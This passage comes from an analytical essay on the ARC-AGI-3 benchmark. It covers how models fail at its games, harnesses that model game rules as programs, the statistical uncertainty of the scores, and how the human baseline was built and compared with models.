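Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and wasted actions testing the wrong rules. GPT-5.5 played ls20, in which the player has to transform a key to match a target, as if it were Breakout. This is direct evidence that models try to match a game to one they already know, and that doing so can mislead them in these games. But a study of failures will miss the cases in which recognition works, because those look like quick wins.

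In the third type of failure, a model won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model kept to its theory and failed to complete it. Its score for the game was 2.04%. Since the first of seven levels carries 1/28 of the weight, its score for that level must have been about 57%. The model therefore received more than half marks under RHAE for a win based on a false theory, although the low weight of first levels limited the effect on its game score.

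The two models had different weaknesses that were not visible in their similar scores. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, but had trouble committing to any of them. In ar25, for example, it identified the game's central mirror effect and then went back to considering Tetris and Pong.

The evidence on GPT-5.5 is weaker because the model's reasoning was not visible in the standard test. ARC Prize used a separate analysis mode that encouraged it to describe its thinking, and this may have changed how it played. The article also gives no counts for the three types of failure, so it is better evidence that they occur than of how common they are.

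### GPT-6 Astra's notes and action counts

GPT-6 Astra's replays contain much more precise descriptions of the games. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact shorthand for objects, controls and plans. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 stand for colours. In another note, it listed the coordinates of the controls, including a rotation control at (49,18). Notes this specific are easy to check, since anyone can click on that cell and see whether something rotates.

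The action counts also suggest that the model understood the games, because blind search in the game could not have kept them so low. At its highest reasoning setting, and with OpenAI's own features for keeping its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level.

ARC Prize found that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics, although it had expected models to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve. If this pattern holds, the action count is useful for detecting brute force but not for measuring how well a model understands a game.

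A model may also finish a game in few actions because it recognizes the game. Ruling this out requires evidence about what the model had seen before and how it performs when a familiar-looking game breaks the usual rules.

In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra could also write and run its own code. For the maze-like game tu93, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. This is better evidence of rule discovery than a high score, because a wrong theory would soon produce wrong predictions. However, it is evidence about the model together with its tools, and the people in the human baseline had no such tools.

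### Writing the rules as a program

*Schema* describes a harness built around this kind of checking. The language model writes its theory of a game as a program, which takes the current screen, a proposed action and any information remembered from earlier, and predicts the next screen. The system works in four steps, which the model can repeat and combine as it likes:

1. The model writes or revises the program.
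2. The harness runs the recorded actions through the program and lists every wrong prediction.
3. The model chooses a target and has the harness search inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches it. This uses no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. If the screen differs from the prediction, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns control to the model.

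In ls20, for example, a program wrongly predicted that a key would stay orange when it turned blue, because the program had no rule for a tile that changes colours. Adding that rule raised the number of correct predictions from 138 to all 139 of those recorded.

To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. They ran each version with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the highest human action counts, allowing 2,000 actions per game.

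| Version | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking against past observations | 62.3% |
| No planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| No checking during execution | 52.4% |

Every removal lowered the score, but the ranking of the parts is uncertain because, with only ten games, one game going from complete success to complete failure changes the average by ten points. The individual runs help explain the differences. In ar25, without the check against past observations, a revision meant to fix one problem lowered the program's agreement with those observations from 97.7% to 65.2%. In ls20, without checks during execution, the model assumed that it could refuel repeatedly at the same station. The result of the first action in a 43-action plan contradicted this, but the harness carried out the other 42 and the player ran out of energy.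 Across the ten games, 58% of the actions in the version without these execution checks came after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

Another ls20 run shows why knowing the rules and playing well should be measured separately. The version without planning began level 5 with a program that had passed all 252 checks, yet it took 233 actions to finish the level, while the full system took 65. If neither run reached the cap on level scores, the faster one would have scored almost 13 times as much. An observer who saw only the scores might easily conclude that the slower version had failed to learn the game.

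Passing the checks does not prove that a program contains the right rules, because a program that only stored every past screen and action would also pass. That program would fail in a new situation, so correct predictions there are much better evidence. *Schema* reports an example from MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms. GPT-6 Astra learned in one room that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops them or they reach ordinary ground. Almost 25,000 actions later, it entered a different ice maze, where a memorised sequence from the first room would have been useless. It added the new layout to its program and left the existing rules unchanged. The program found a 38-action route to a gem, and every screen along the way matched its prediction.

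### Testing knowledge of the rules directly

A tester can also let players explore and then test what they have learned, much as MicroDYN scores knowledge separately from control. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, did this with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. Players explore a world without a goal, reset it as often as they like and decide when they are ready for one of three tasks:

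- **Prediction:** They watch a recording with parts of the screen covered and choose the correct ending from six options.
- **Change detection:** They play a version in which one rule changes partway through, and identify when it changed.
- **Planning:** They try to reach a given arrangement of the grid without resetting.

The change-detection task is the cleverest of the three because knowing a winning sequence doesn't help. A player has to know how the world normally behaves to notice that a rule has changed.

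The human reference score, based on 517 people, was 90.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, scored 39.9% overall, with 55.8% for planning, 44.2% for prediction and 19.8% for change detection. The planning score is less impressive given that random play reached the target about 40% of the time when allowed 1,000 steps. The prediction score is about what a model would get if it knew the answer a third of the time and guessed the rest.

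The gap between people and models is also hard to interpret. The human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, so five successes were enough for full marks, and the score reflects a strong performer more than a typical person. More importantly, a program with access to the true rules also did worse than the human reference on all three tasks. Its methods were fairly crude (for example, it looked for changed rules by acting at random), but its result shows that a low score does not necessarily mean a model has not found the rules.

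Warrier and colleagues also found that about a quarter of people's distinct actions were resetting or waiting to see what happened, compared with at most 7% for any of the five models in the main comparison. People often repeated similar actions after a reset, as an experimenter would when changing one detail at a time. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. This suggests that people experimented more systematically, although Warrier and colleagues did not test whether resetting more often would have helped the models.

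#### Giving the model the rules

Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) separated finding rules from using them in *DiG-bench*, a set of 70 text games with hidden rules and goals. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the games with and without a short description of the rules and winning condition, which contained no advice on strategy. The model won 18 games without the description and 69 with it, so nearly all of the difficulty for this model lay in finding the rules. The same comparison would be useful for ARC-AGI-3. If a model still played badly after reading the rules, its low score without them would not be good evidence that it is bad at discovering them.

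One DiG-bench game resembles Wason's 2-4-6 task. The player asks whether strings of the letters a, b, c and d fit a hidden rule, then classifies eight new strings in a quiz. In a run with the Schema harness, GPT-6 Astra's first hypothesis was that the strings had to end in "a". When "ba" failed, it added that they must also start with "a". It then tried "ac", which its rule excluded, and got a yes. Most of Wason's students rarely ran tests like this one. The model switched to the hypothesis that a string needs more a's than b's and classified all eight quiz strings correctly, which had a 1 in 256 chance of happening by guessing.

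#### Asking which evidence matters

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know which observations support their conclusions. Its 474 games tell the model the rules but hide a fact, so they measure how well models gather and use evidence rather than whether they discover rules. In a simple example, the model must find a secret number from 1 to 4 by asking whether it is odd, whether it is greater than 2, or whether it is a particular number.

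In the evidence-necessity probe, the researchers gave a model the answers to every possible question and asked it to solve the game. They then asked it which answers it didn't need, removed those, and had it solve the game again.

| Model | Solved with all evidence | Share of evidence removed | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.8% | 83% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.8% | 76% | 37.9% |
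| Qwen3-max | 46.3% | 62% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 42.5% | 65% | 18.2% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that models are better at using evidence than at recognising which parts of it are indispensable. That is plausible, but the question the models were asked may have been ambiguous. Suppose the secret number is 3, from a range of 1 to 4. The answer "it is 3" is enough to identify it, and so are "it is odd" and "it is greater than 2" together. A model that considered the three answers one at a time could correctly call each unnecessary, because the other two would be enough, even though removing all three would leave no evidence.

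Another of their tests avoids this problem. In it, the game gives a false answer to the model's second question and corrects it on the next turn. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 74.2% to 57.6%, and GPT-5.4's from 49.2% to 36.7%. Models that tracked which conclusions depended on which answers should have lost much less. These models are all older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results may not apply to the current leading models.

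### What written notes prove

Notes like GPT-6 Astra's show that a model has put a rule into words or symbols, but they may leave out much of what it knows. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once it could retain its private reasoning and condense long histories, so its visible notes were evidently missing some useful information. GPT-6 Astra also achieved its best action counts in a test condition where outsiders could not see all of the reasoning it carried forward.

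A model may also fail to act on correct notes. In ka59, GPT-5.5 identified two target outlines and a second character that the player could switch to, but never committed to a plan based on them. A model that takes good notes may also play well for other reasons. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that keeps files of confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together, so it does not show how much the files contributed.

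The best way to find out whether a model relies on its notes is to change them. For example, a tester could swap the coordinates of two controls in GPT-6 Astra's notes and see which one the model clicks next. If it clicks the wrong control, it was relying on the notes; otherwise, it either had the information elsewhere or worked it out again from the screen. A tester could also ask the model to predict the results of several actions, including some it does not plan to take, and score these predictions separately from its play.

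Such questions might affect how the model plays, as the analysis mode may have done with GPT-5.5. This is hard to avoid with people, who will remember the questions, but a tester can copy the game and the model's context, question the model in one copy and let it play on in the other.

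## How repeatable the scores are

A replay shows how a model played a game once. A second run might go differently, and so might a run on other games built to the same design rules. If the score would vary a lot between runs or between such games, one score is weak evidence of how well a model learns new tasks.

### Where the error comes from

The choice of environments is one source of error. ARC Prize tests models on 55 semi-private games, but its designers could have produced many other sets of 55, and a model would do better on some than on others. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same official harness, scored 13.3% on the 25 public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Some of this gap may come from a difference in difficulty, but ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. Its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes the public games as easier for both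 people and AI, while its *Official Testing Policy* describes them as harder.

Scores also vary when the same model plays the same games again. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* reports three full runs on the public games for each of 16 set-ups, which combine two OpenAI models, two reasoning settings per model and four harnesses. One set-up scored 66.5%, 69.0% and 76.9%, a range of 10.4 points. Across all 48 runs, the standard deviation between runs of the same set-up works out at about 3.1 points. Two single runs would therefore have to differ by about 8.6 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. In the same study, runs of the same set-up also differed on other agent tests, by up to 7.5 points on 106 mazes and up to 7.9 points on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

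The games are deterministic, so any randomness comes from the player. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so it may try a different key first on each run. When there is no evidence yet of which option is better, as in the luck problem that led ARC Prize to change the baseline, a wrong choice can add many actions.

Because levels depend on earlier ones, a small accident can have a large effect on the score. In an environment with seven levels, a model that gets stuck on level 2 scores at most 3.6%, while one that happens to get past it might reach 100%. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* describes an agent that scored 4.8% on one public game using GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. The same agent had scored between 48% and 100% on that game with a weaker model or a lower setting. In another run, it took 1,008 actions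 to complete the first level of sk48, where the human baseline is 61. The official cut-off would have stopped it after about 305 actions, with a score of zero for the whole game.

Technical failures also affect scores. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, if a model doesn't produce complete output, the remaining tasks count as wrong. Repeating only the interrupted games would bias scores upward instead, because a struggling model plays for longer, so the games it finds hard are more likely to be interrupted and repeated. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* therefore discarded and repeated the whole set of games after an unrecoverable failure.

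### The margin of error with 55 environments

The standard error of a score is roughly how far it would typically be from the model's average over all environments of the same kind. To estimate it, one divides the standard deviation between environment scores by the square root of the number of environments. With 55 environments and a standard deviation of 40 points:

Standard error = 40 / √55 = 5.4 points

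95% interval = score ± 1.96 × 5.4 = score ± 10.6 points

A model that scored 60% might therefore have a true average anywhere from about 49% to 71%.

A standard deviation of 40 is realistic for a model in the middle of the scale, because game scores tend to be very high or very low. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, one set-up with GPT-5.4 scored 100%, 0.1%, 66.4% and 4.8% on the first four public games in alphabetical order. Their standard deviation is 49 points, and four other set-ups have standard deviations between 41 and 55 on the same games.

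A total score also limits the standard deviation, which is largest if the model gets either 0% or 100% on every environment. For GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% through the minimal interface, this maximum is about 48 points, which would make the 95% interval about ±13 points. The actual interval could be much narrower, but calculating it requires the 55 separate scores.

Treating levels as independent items would make the error look much smaller. With seven levels in each of the 55 environments and the same standard deviation of 40, the standard error across all 385 levels would appear to be only 2.0 points. Funke and colleagues suspected this mistake in the analysis of months in the Tailorshop. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is the number of levels per environment and r is the correlation between levels of the same environment. If r is 0.5, the standard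 error doubles to 4.1 points. If r is 1, all seven levels give the same information, and the standard error returns to 5.4 points.

### Dividing the error between its sources

Generalisability theory, which Cronbach helped to develop after his work on construct validity, estimates how much each source contributes to the error. A tester can then calculate which change to the test would reduce the error most. For ARC-AGI-3, the variance between a model's environment scores has three main components:

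- **Difficulty:** some environments are harder for every model.
- **Fit:** some environments suit one model better than another.
- **Runs:** the same model gets different results on the same environment.

The 48 runs allow a rough estimate of the last component. If accidents in different games are unrelated, a standard deviation of 3.1 points in the average of 25 games implies a standard deviation of about 15.5 points in a single game, or a variance of about 240. Subtracting this from the total variance in the example above, which is 40², or 1,600, leaves 1,360 for the other two components. Suppose difficulty accounts for 960 of this and fit for 400.

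Error variance of one score = (difficulty + fit + runs / k) / n

Error variance of the gap between two models = 2 × (fit + runs / k) / n

Here n is the number of environments and k is how many times the model plays each one. The second formula has no term for difficulty because both models play the same environments.

| Design | Games played per model | Standard error of a score | Standard error of a gap |
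|---|---|---|---|
| 55 environments, once each | 55 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 55 environments, three times each | 165 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| 165 environments, once each | 165 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

With these figures, adding new environments reduces the error far more than repeating runs does. It is also much more expensive, because a designer has to invent each environment and ten people have to try it.

Repeat runs are more useful for comparing two versions of a harness on a fixed set of games. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* tested an instruction that told an agent to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. When scores were averaged over three runs, the instruction raised them in all four combinations of model and reasoning setting, by a mean of 4.3 points. With only the second run of each set-up, the mean gain would have been 1.0 point, and the instruction would have appeared to lower the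 score in two of the combinations.

### Reliability when the test takers are related models

The original Tower of London had very low internal consistency. Internal consistency depends partly on how much the test takers differ, as the results from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test showed. It is high when the items rank people in a similar order, so if everyone were equally able, it would be about zero, however precisely the test measured each person.

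ARC Prize's *Results* lists 19 scores for ARC-AGI-3 up to 20 November 2026. Six are above 96%, ten are at or below about 10%, and three are in between. The standard deviation of these scores is 44 points, so even a standard error of 5.4 points would give a reliability of about .98. Among the top six models, however, the standard deviation is only 1.5 points, and the standard error of a score in that range could be as large as 1.7 points. The test reliably distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but its ranking of the top six could be entirely due to chance.

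These models' scores are also not independent. Three of the top six models are versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 and two are versions of Google's Gemini 4. Models from the same developer are likely to share training data and methods. If two versions fail the same game for the same reason, the second failure adds little information.

Items may also agree for reasons other than the construct they are meant to measure. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the underlying abilities researchers extract from models' test scores are often stand-ins for model size. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so scores on those tests correlate even if the tests were meant to measure different things. High internal consistency in ARC-AGI-3 would therefore be weak evidence that its games measure learning efficiency.

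The *ARC-AGI-3* page of Stanford's AIMS lab analyses the results of five AI models on 117 public levels. It uses a Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends on the difference between the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The Rasch model was very good at predicting results it had not been fitted to, giving a success a higher probability than a failure in 96.5% of comparisons. But it assumes that items are independent once ability and difficulty are known. ARC-AGI-3 breaks this assumption because anyone who completes level 4 must have completed level 3, which makes prediction easier without making the score more reliable. Five AI models are also too few for a good estimate of how abilities vary.

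### What ARC Prize reports about uncertainty

ARC Prize bases each official score on a single run. For GPT-6 Astra, it gives one figure per test condition, with no margin of error. Bean and colleagues found that this is common among AI benchmarks, but it means readers can't tell whether small differences on the leaderboard are due to chance.

Cost is the obvious reason for not repeating runs. The testing policy limits each run on the semi-private set to $10,000, but all 12 GPT-6 Astra runs exceeded that, costing between $17,000 and $50,000 each and about $359,000 in total. Two more runs of the condition that produced 99.9% would have added about $38,000, which leaving out one of the less important reasoning settings would have paid for.

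ARC Prize allows for differences between sets of games when it checks outside submissions. It treats a public and a semi-private score as in good agreement if they are within 15 points of each other. With a standard deviation of 40 points in both sets, sampling alone would produce a gap of more than 15 points about one time in eight, so a narrower limit would often reject honest results. But a 15-point limit could also miss a system that gained ten points by overfitting to the public games.

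The most important missing data are the scores for individual semi-private games. The AIMS lab notes that ARC Prize publishes only totals for that set. If it published each model's 55 scores in the same order, without naming the games, anyone could calculate standard errors and compare models game by game. This would reveal almost nothing about the games. Even two repeat runs of one leading model on the semi-private set would show whether the estimate of 3.1 points from the public games is roughly right for that set too.

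### Scores close to 100%

GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's own features for keeping its reasoning, scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at six reasoning settings, and its best score did not come from the highest setting. Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so this range equals fewer than two failed games. The top six models on the leaderboard, from GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37% to GPT-6.2 at 100%, span the equivalent of two games, so one accident on an early level could change their order.

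Repeat runs also agree more closely near the ceiling. The best set-up in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* scored 97.5% and 98.2% in its two valid runs. Scores have little room to vary once an agent finishes nearly everything, so this agreement does not by itself show high precision. A score can even fall when an agent uses fewer actions in total. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level at two reasoning settings. At the higher setting it needed 589 fewer actions, but its score was 0.2 points lower. This happened because credit for efficiency is capped on each level, so savings beyond the cap on one level do not fully make up for extra actions on another.

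A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. To score 100%, GPT-6.2 must have completed all 55 environments. A model that fails 5% of such environments would still complete 55 in a row about 6% of the time, so the result does not quite rule out a 5% failure rate.

### Average or consistent success

Two models with the same average score can differ in consistency. Suppose one always fails the same 3% of environments and passes the rest, while the other has an independent 97% chance of success on every attempt. Both average 97%, so a single run would not show the difference. If a model got credit only for environments it completed in all of five runs, the first would still score 97%, but the second would score about 86%.

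For ARC-AGI-3, the average score fits the construct better than a score that requires success on every run, because Chollet's formula averages over tasks and over possible courses of practice. A score that requires success on every run also depends on the number of runs. Over 20 runs, the less consistent model's score would fall to 54%. Such a score also can't be compared with a human one, because each person in ARC Prize's study could attempt a game only once.

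Consistency matters more when someone has to decide whether to leave a model unsupervised, since one failure in 20 may be unacceptable however good the average is. The totals from repeat runs are not enough for that decision because they don't show whether the model failed the same tasks each time. In three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, the simplest agent in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* left three, two and three of the 25 public games unfinished. It finished 22 games in all three runs if the failures overlapped as much as possible, but only 17 if they were all in different games.

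## The human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 scores every model against people who visited a testing centre in San Francisco. Many of these visitors did not finish the games, and a model that scores 100% has done about as well as those who did.

### The human study

ARC Prize held sessions at the centre several times a week while its designers were still making the games. It recruited members of the public without selecting for any skill, and did not tell them that the games were an AI test. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game a person finished. People had one attempt at each game. Staff prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes and ended the attempt after 30. Participants could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones.

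The paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate environments and 2,893 attempts. That is about seven attempts per environment, although it also reports that ten people tried each one. The gap may be because an attempt counted only if it lasted more than 30 actions. The ARC Prize post that released the data in April 2026 gives 458 participants, and neither document explains the difference. The smaller number may leave out people whose sessions ARC Prize excluded because they rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones, but this is a guess.

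*HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports of 101 benchmarks for models that process both images and text. Only 49 reports gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the human participants.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize accepted an environment only if at least two people had each finished all its levels. The designers revised or dropped the rest. The claim that people can solve 100% of the environments is therefore true by design. It means that some people can solve each environment, which is much weaker than saying most people can.

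The rule lets through some very hard games. If one person in five can finish a game, the chance that at least two out of ten testers will do so is 62%. If only one person in ten can finish it, the chance is still 26%. A game that fails can also be revised and tested again.

The results for the 25 public environments vary widely:

| Environment | Attempts | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
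| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Across all 25 environments, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the environments, fewer than half of the players finished. Three of the ten people who tried ka59 did not complete its tutorial level.

Many people who didn't finish a game probably gave up, since the median unsuccessful attempt in the whole study lasted 5.9 minutes, far less than the time allowed. The $5 bonus was the same for easy and hard games, which gave people a reason to quit the hard ones. With more time and a stronger incentive, the same people would probably have finished more games, so an unfinished game doesn't show that the person was unable to finish it.

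### How the baseline leaves out people who fail

Because the baseline for a level is the upper median among people who completed it, anyone who gave up drops out of the calculation.

Suppose ten people try a level. Four complete it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and six give up. The baseline is the upper median of the four counts, which is 40 actions. Against this baseline, the four successful players score 115%, 115%, 100% and 44%, and the other six score zero. The mean score for all ten is 37%, and the median is zero.

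If the slowest of the four had also given up, the baseline would fall to 30, and a model that took 40 actions would score 56% instead of 100%. A level can therefore have a stricter baseline when slow players abandon it than when they finish it.

This effect is probably larger in later levels, because fewer people reach them. In bp35, only two people completed the ninth and last level, so the slower of them would set the standard for a fifth of the environment's score.

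### How the average tester scored

OpenAI estimates from the released logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, since it gave the estimate in an article about why its own model had scored badly. But an independent analysis suggests a similar figure.

Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, ranked AI systems among 340 of the released human attempts. For each game, they ranked by the most levels completed and broke ties by the number of actions up to the last completed level. They then averaged each system's rank over the 25 games, counting an exact tie as half a win.

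| System (and model) | RHAE | Share of human attempts beaten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (Claude Opus 4.7) | 5.2% | 16% |
| a-evolve (Claude Opus 4.6) | 12.3% | 26% |
| TELL (Claude Opus 4.6) | 43.9% | 53% |
| Tycho (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100% | 98% |
| Tycho (Claude Opus 5) | 100% | 100% |

A system that scored 43.9% did slightly better than the median human attempt, which fits an average of about 48%. The ranks describe attempts rather than people because the released files do not show which attempts came from the same person. The ranks also cover only the public games, and the average person might do better or worse on the semi-private ones.

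At launch, ARC Prize reported that humans could solve 100% of the environments, while AI systems scored below 1%. *momom2's shortform*, a series of forum comments, calls this contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get the result it wanted. The complaint is partly fair, because the human figure is the share of environments that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is an average efficiency score. Comparing average scores would still show a very large gap, with roughly 48% for humans and 0.5% for AI systems.

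The choice of comparison matters more for scores in the middle of the scale. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. That looks far below human level if people score 100%, but is only about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

### Which humans count as "human level"?

ARC Prize's human baseline leaves out people who did not complete the level. In the summary of its September report, ARC Prize compares GPT-6 Astra with "the median tested human", but its scoring documentation describes the baseline more accurately as "typical proficient human performance".

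One could instead compare models with a typical person, as psychologists do when they norm a test. They give the test to a sample that represents the population, include the people who do badly, and report where a new score falls in the whole distribution. The Tower of London norms from Mainz are an example. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a similar method for AI tests, in which a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks as the models, with the same instructions and tools.

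ARC Prize's participants varied in job, age and education, but all of them could get to a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize describes those who tried each game as a "small uncontrolled panel". Ten or so people per game is too few to estimate precisely how the general population would do. If 5 of 10 testers finish a game, the share of the population that would finish it could plausibly be from about a quarter to three quarters.

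The best argument for using successful players as the baseline comes from ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which takes people's ability to learn new skills as the standard. On this definition, if somebody can learn a game, a generally intelligent system should be able to learn it too, and people who gave up tell us little about how efficiently it can be learned. This makes sense for a single game, but across many games the standard combines the successes of different people, and possibly no individual would meet it. The earlier ARC-AGI-2 also required at least two people to solve each task at least partly. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, says its author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the benchmark's 120 semi-private tasks.

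The strictest baseline is the best human player's result. ARC Prize's original baseline, the second-best result, was nearly as strict. The drawback is that the standard depends on how many people tried the game, since the best of the 54 attempts at lp85 is likely to be better than the best of ten. Lehmann and colleagues found that their system with Claude Opus 5 equalled or beat the best recorded human attempt on all 25 public games.

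The choice of standard hardly matters for the strongest current systems, at least on the public games. But a model that scores 45% could be "about average", "well below a successful player" or "nowhere near the best", depending on the standard.

### Whether equal scores mean the same thing

Better sampling would make the human baseline more accurate, but it would not show that a score means the same thing for a person and a model. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition, which is that test takers with the same level of the attribute being measured must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. A maths test full of long English sentences fails this condition if people who are still learning English score lower than fluent speakers who are equally good at maths.

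A common way to check is to model each item as follows:

Item score = α + λ × attribute + noise

Here α is the average score for people with an attribute level of zero, and λ is how much the average score rises with each unit of the attribute. Researchers estimate α and λ separately in each group and check whether each is the same across groups. A weaker version of the condition requires only λ to be the same.

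Suppose α is 10 and λ is 5 for people, while α is 30 and λ is 2 for models. A score of 50 indicates an ability of 8 in a person and 10 in a model. A score of 40 indicates 6 in a person and 5 in a model. The model is more able than the person when both score 50 but less able when both score 40, so no single correction would make the scores comparable.

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers must check for invariance before treating a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait. That is a demanding standard. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, notes that human surveys often lack strict invariance and that researchers dispute whether comparisons between human cultures need it. A small violation need not ruin a comparison, so it matters how large the violation is and which group it favours.

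#### People and models on the same games

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison for ARC-AGI-3 in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*. They paid people to think aloud while playing the public games, then compared 144 completed games from 64 people with 119 games that language models had completed using three advanced harnesses.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
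| Rules recognised before first seeing them work | 4.0% | 7.3–11.3% |
| Games in which the player described a rule only roughly | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Information-seeking actions taken without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Average actions between a rule's first effect and recognising it | 90.8 | 24.4 |
| Average actions to finish a level after recognising its main rules | 95.1 | 49.2 |

People and models both relied on prior knowledge. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and a model compared the game lf52 to peg solitaire. But they described the rules differently. In tu93, a person noticed that an enemy followed their path and planned to lure it away, but didn't work out its delay. A model recorded which rows an enemy patrolled and that it took eight moves to go there and back.

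In the last row of the table, which matters most for the baseline, people needed almost twice as many actions as models even after they understood a level, so their higher counts do not come only from slower learning. Some of the difference probably comes from planning, where a model that can write code has an advantage. If RHAE is supposed to measure learning, these extra actions make the baseline too lenient for models. Liu and colleagues confirmed only 136 slips, such as clicking just outside a button, in 136,876 actions, so slips contribute very little to the human count.

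These figures are approximate. A language model did most of the labelling, although the researchers agreed with 97 of the 100 recognition labels they checked. It is also easier to see when models recognise a rule, because they write their reasoning down, while people do not say everything they think. This could exaggerate the gap in the fourth row, but it cannot explain the gap in the fifth, because detecting people's understanding too late would make their remaining action count look smaller.

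People's action counts also depend on test conditions, including motivation. Liu and colleagues told players that detailed commentary mattered more than speed and gave them up to an hour per game. These players averaged about 950 actions per completed game, compared with about 685 per game in the official baselines, going by the totals in *Tycho*. The instructions explain only part of the difference, because the mix of games also differed and the longer time limit let slower players finish.

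ARC Prize also treats low effort differently in people and models. It removed the sessions of people who skipped through the games, but a model that gives up early still scores zero. Removing those sessions probably changes the baselines very little, since people who gave up would not have counted towards them anyway, but it raises the human completion rates. People also see coloured pictures, while models usually receive grids of numbers.

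#### Tests that did not carry over

Researchers have found large failures of this kind with questionnaires. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. They compared the scores with what the models did in related tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advising on moral dilemmas.

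Some of the usual checks went well. When the researchers reworded the questions, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 Americans. The tests also correlated with each other as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47). But reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers, and one model gave the same answer on only 19% of the sexism items.

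The scores also failed to predict behavior. Their correlations with the related tasks were weak or negative, and some of the models with the lowest sexism scores wrote the most stereotyped letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit". Earlier studies had found that these scores do relate to behavior in people. Jung and colleagues used only one task per test, and another task might have given a different result. Still, the study shows that tests can correlate with each other as expected without measuring in models what they measure in people.

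One likely reason is that models respond to the format of a questionnaire. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models with human respondents and found that response bias, such as a tendency to agree with any statement, governed the models' apparent consistency. *GYROval* reports that, in a study of 56 models, response bias explained 81–90% of the variance in models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's.

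ARC-AGI-3 is much less exposed to this problem, because a model cannot complete a level by agreeing with it. The designers also made the games for both people and machines. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than successful testers on most levels. Measurement invariance is necessary to conclude from this that the model learns more efficiently than people do, but not to report the count itself.

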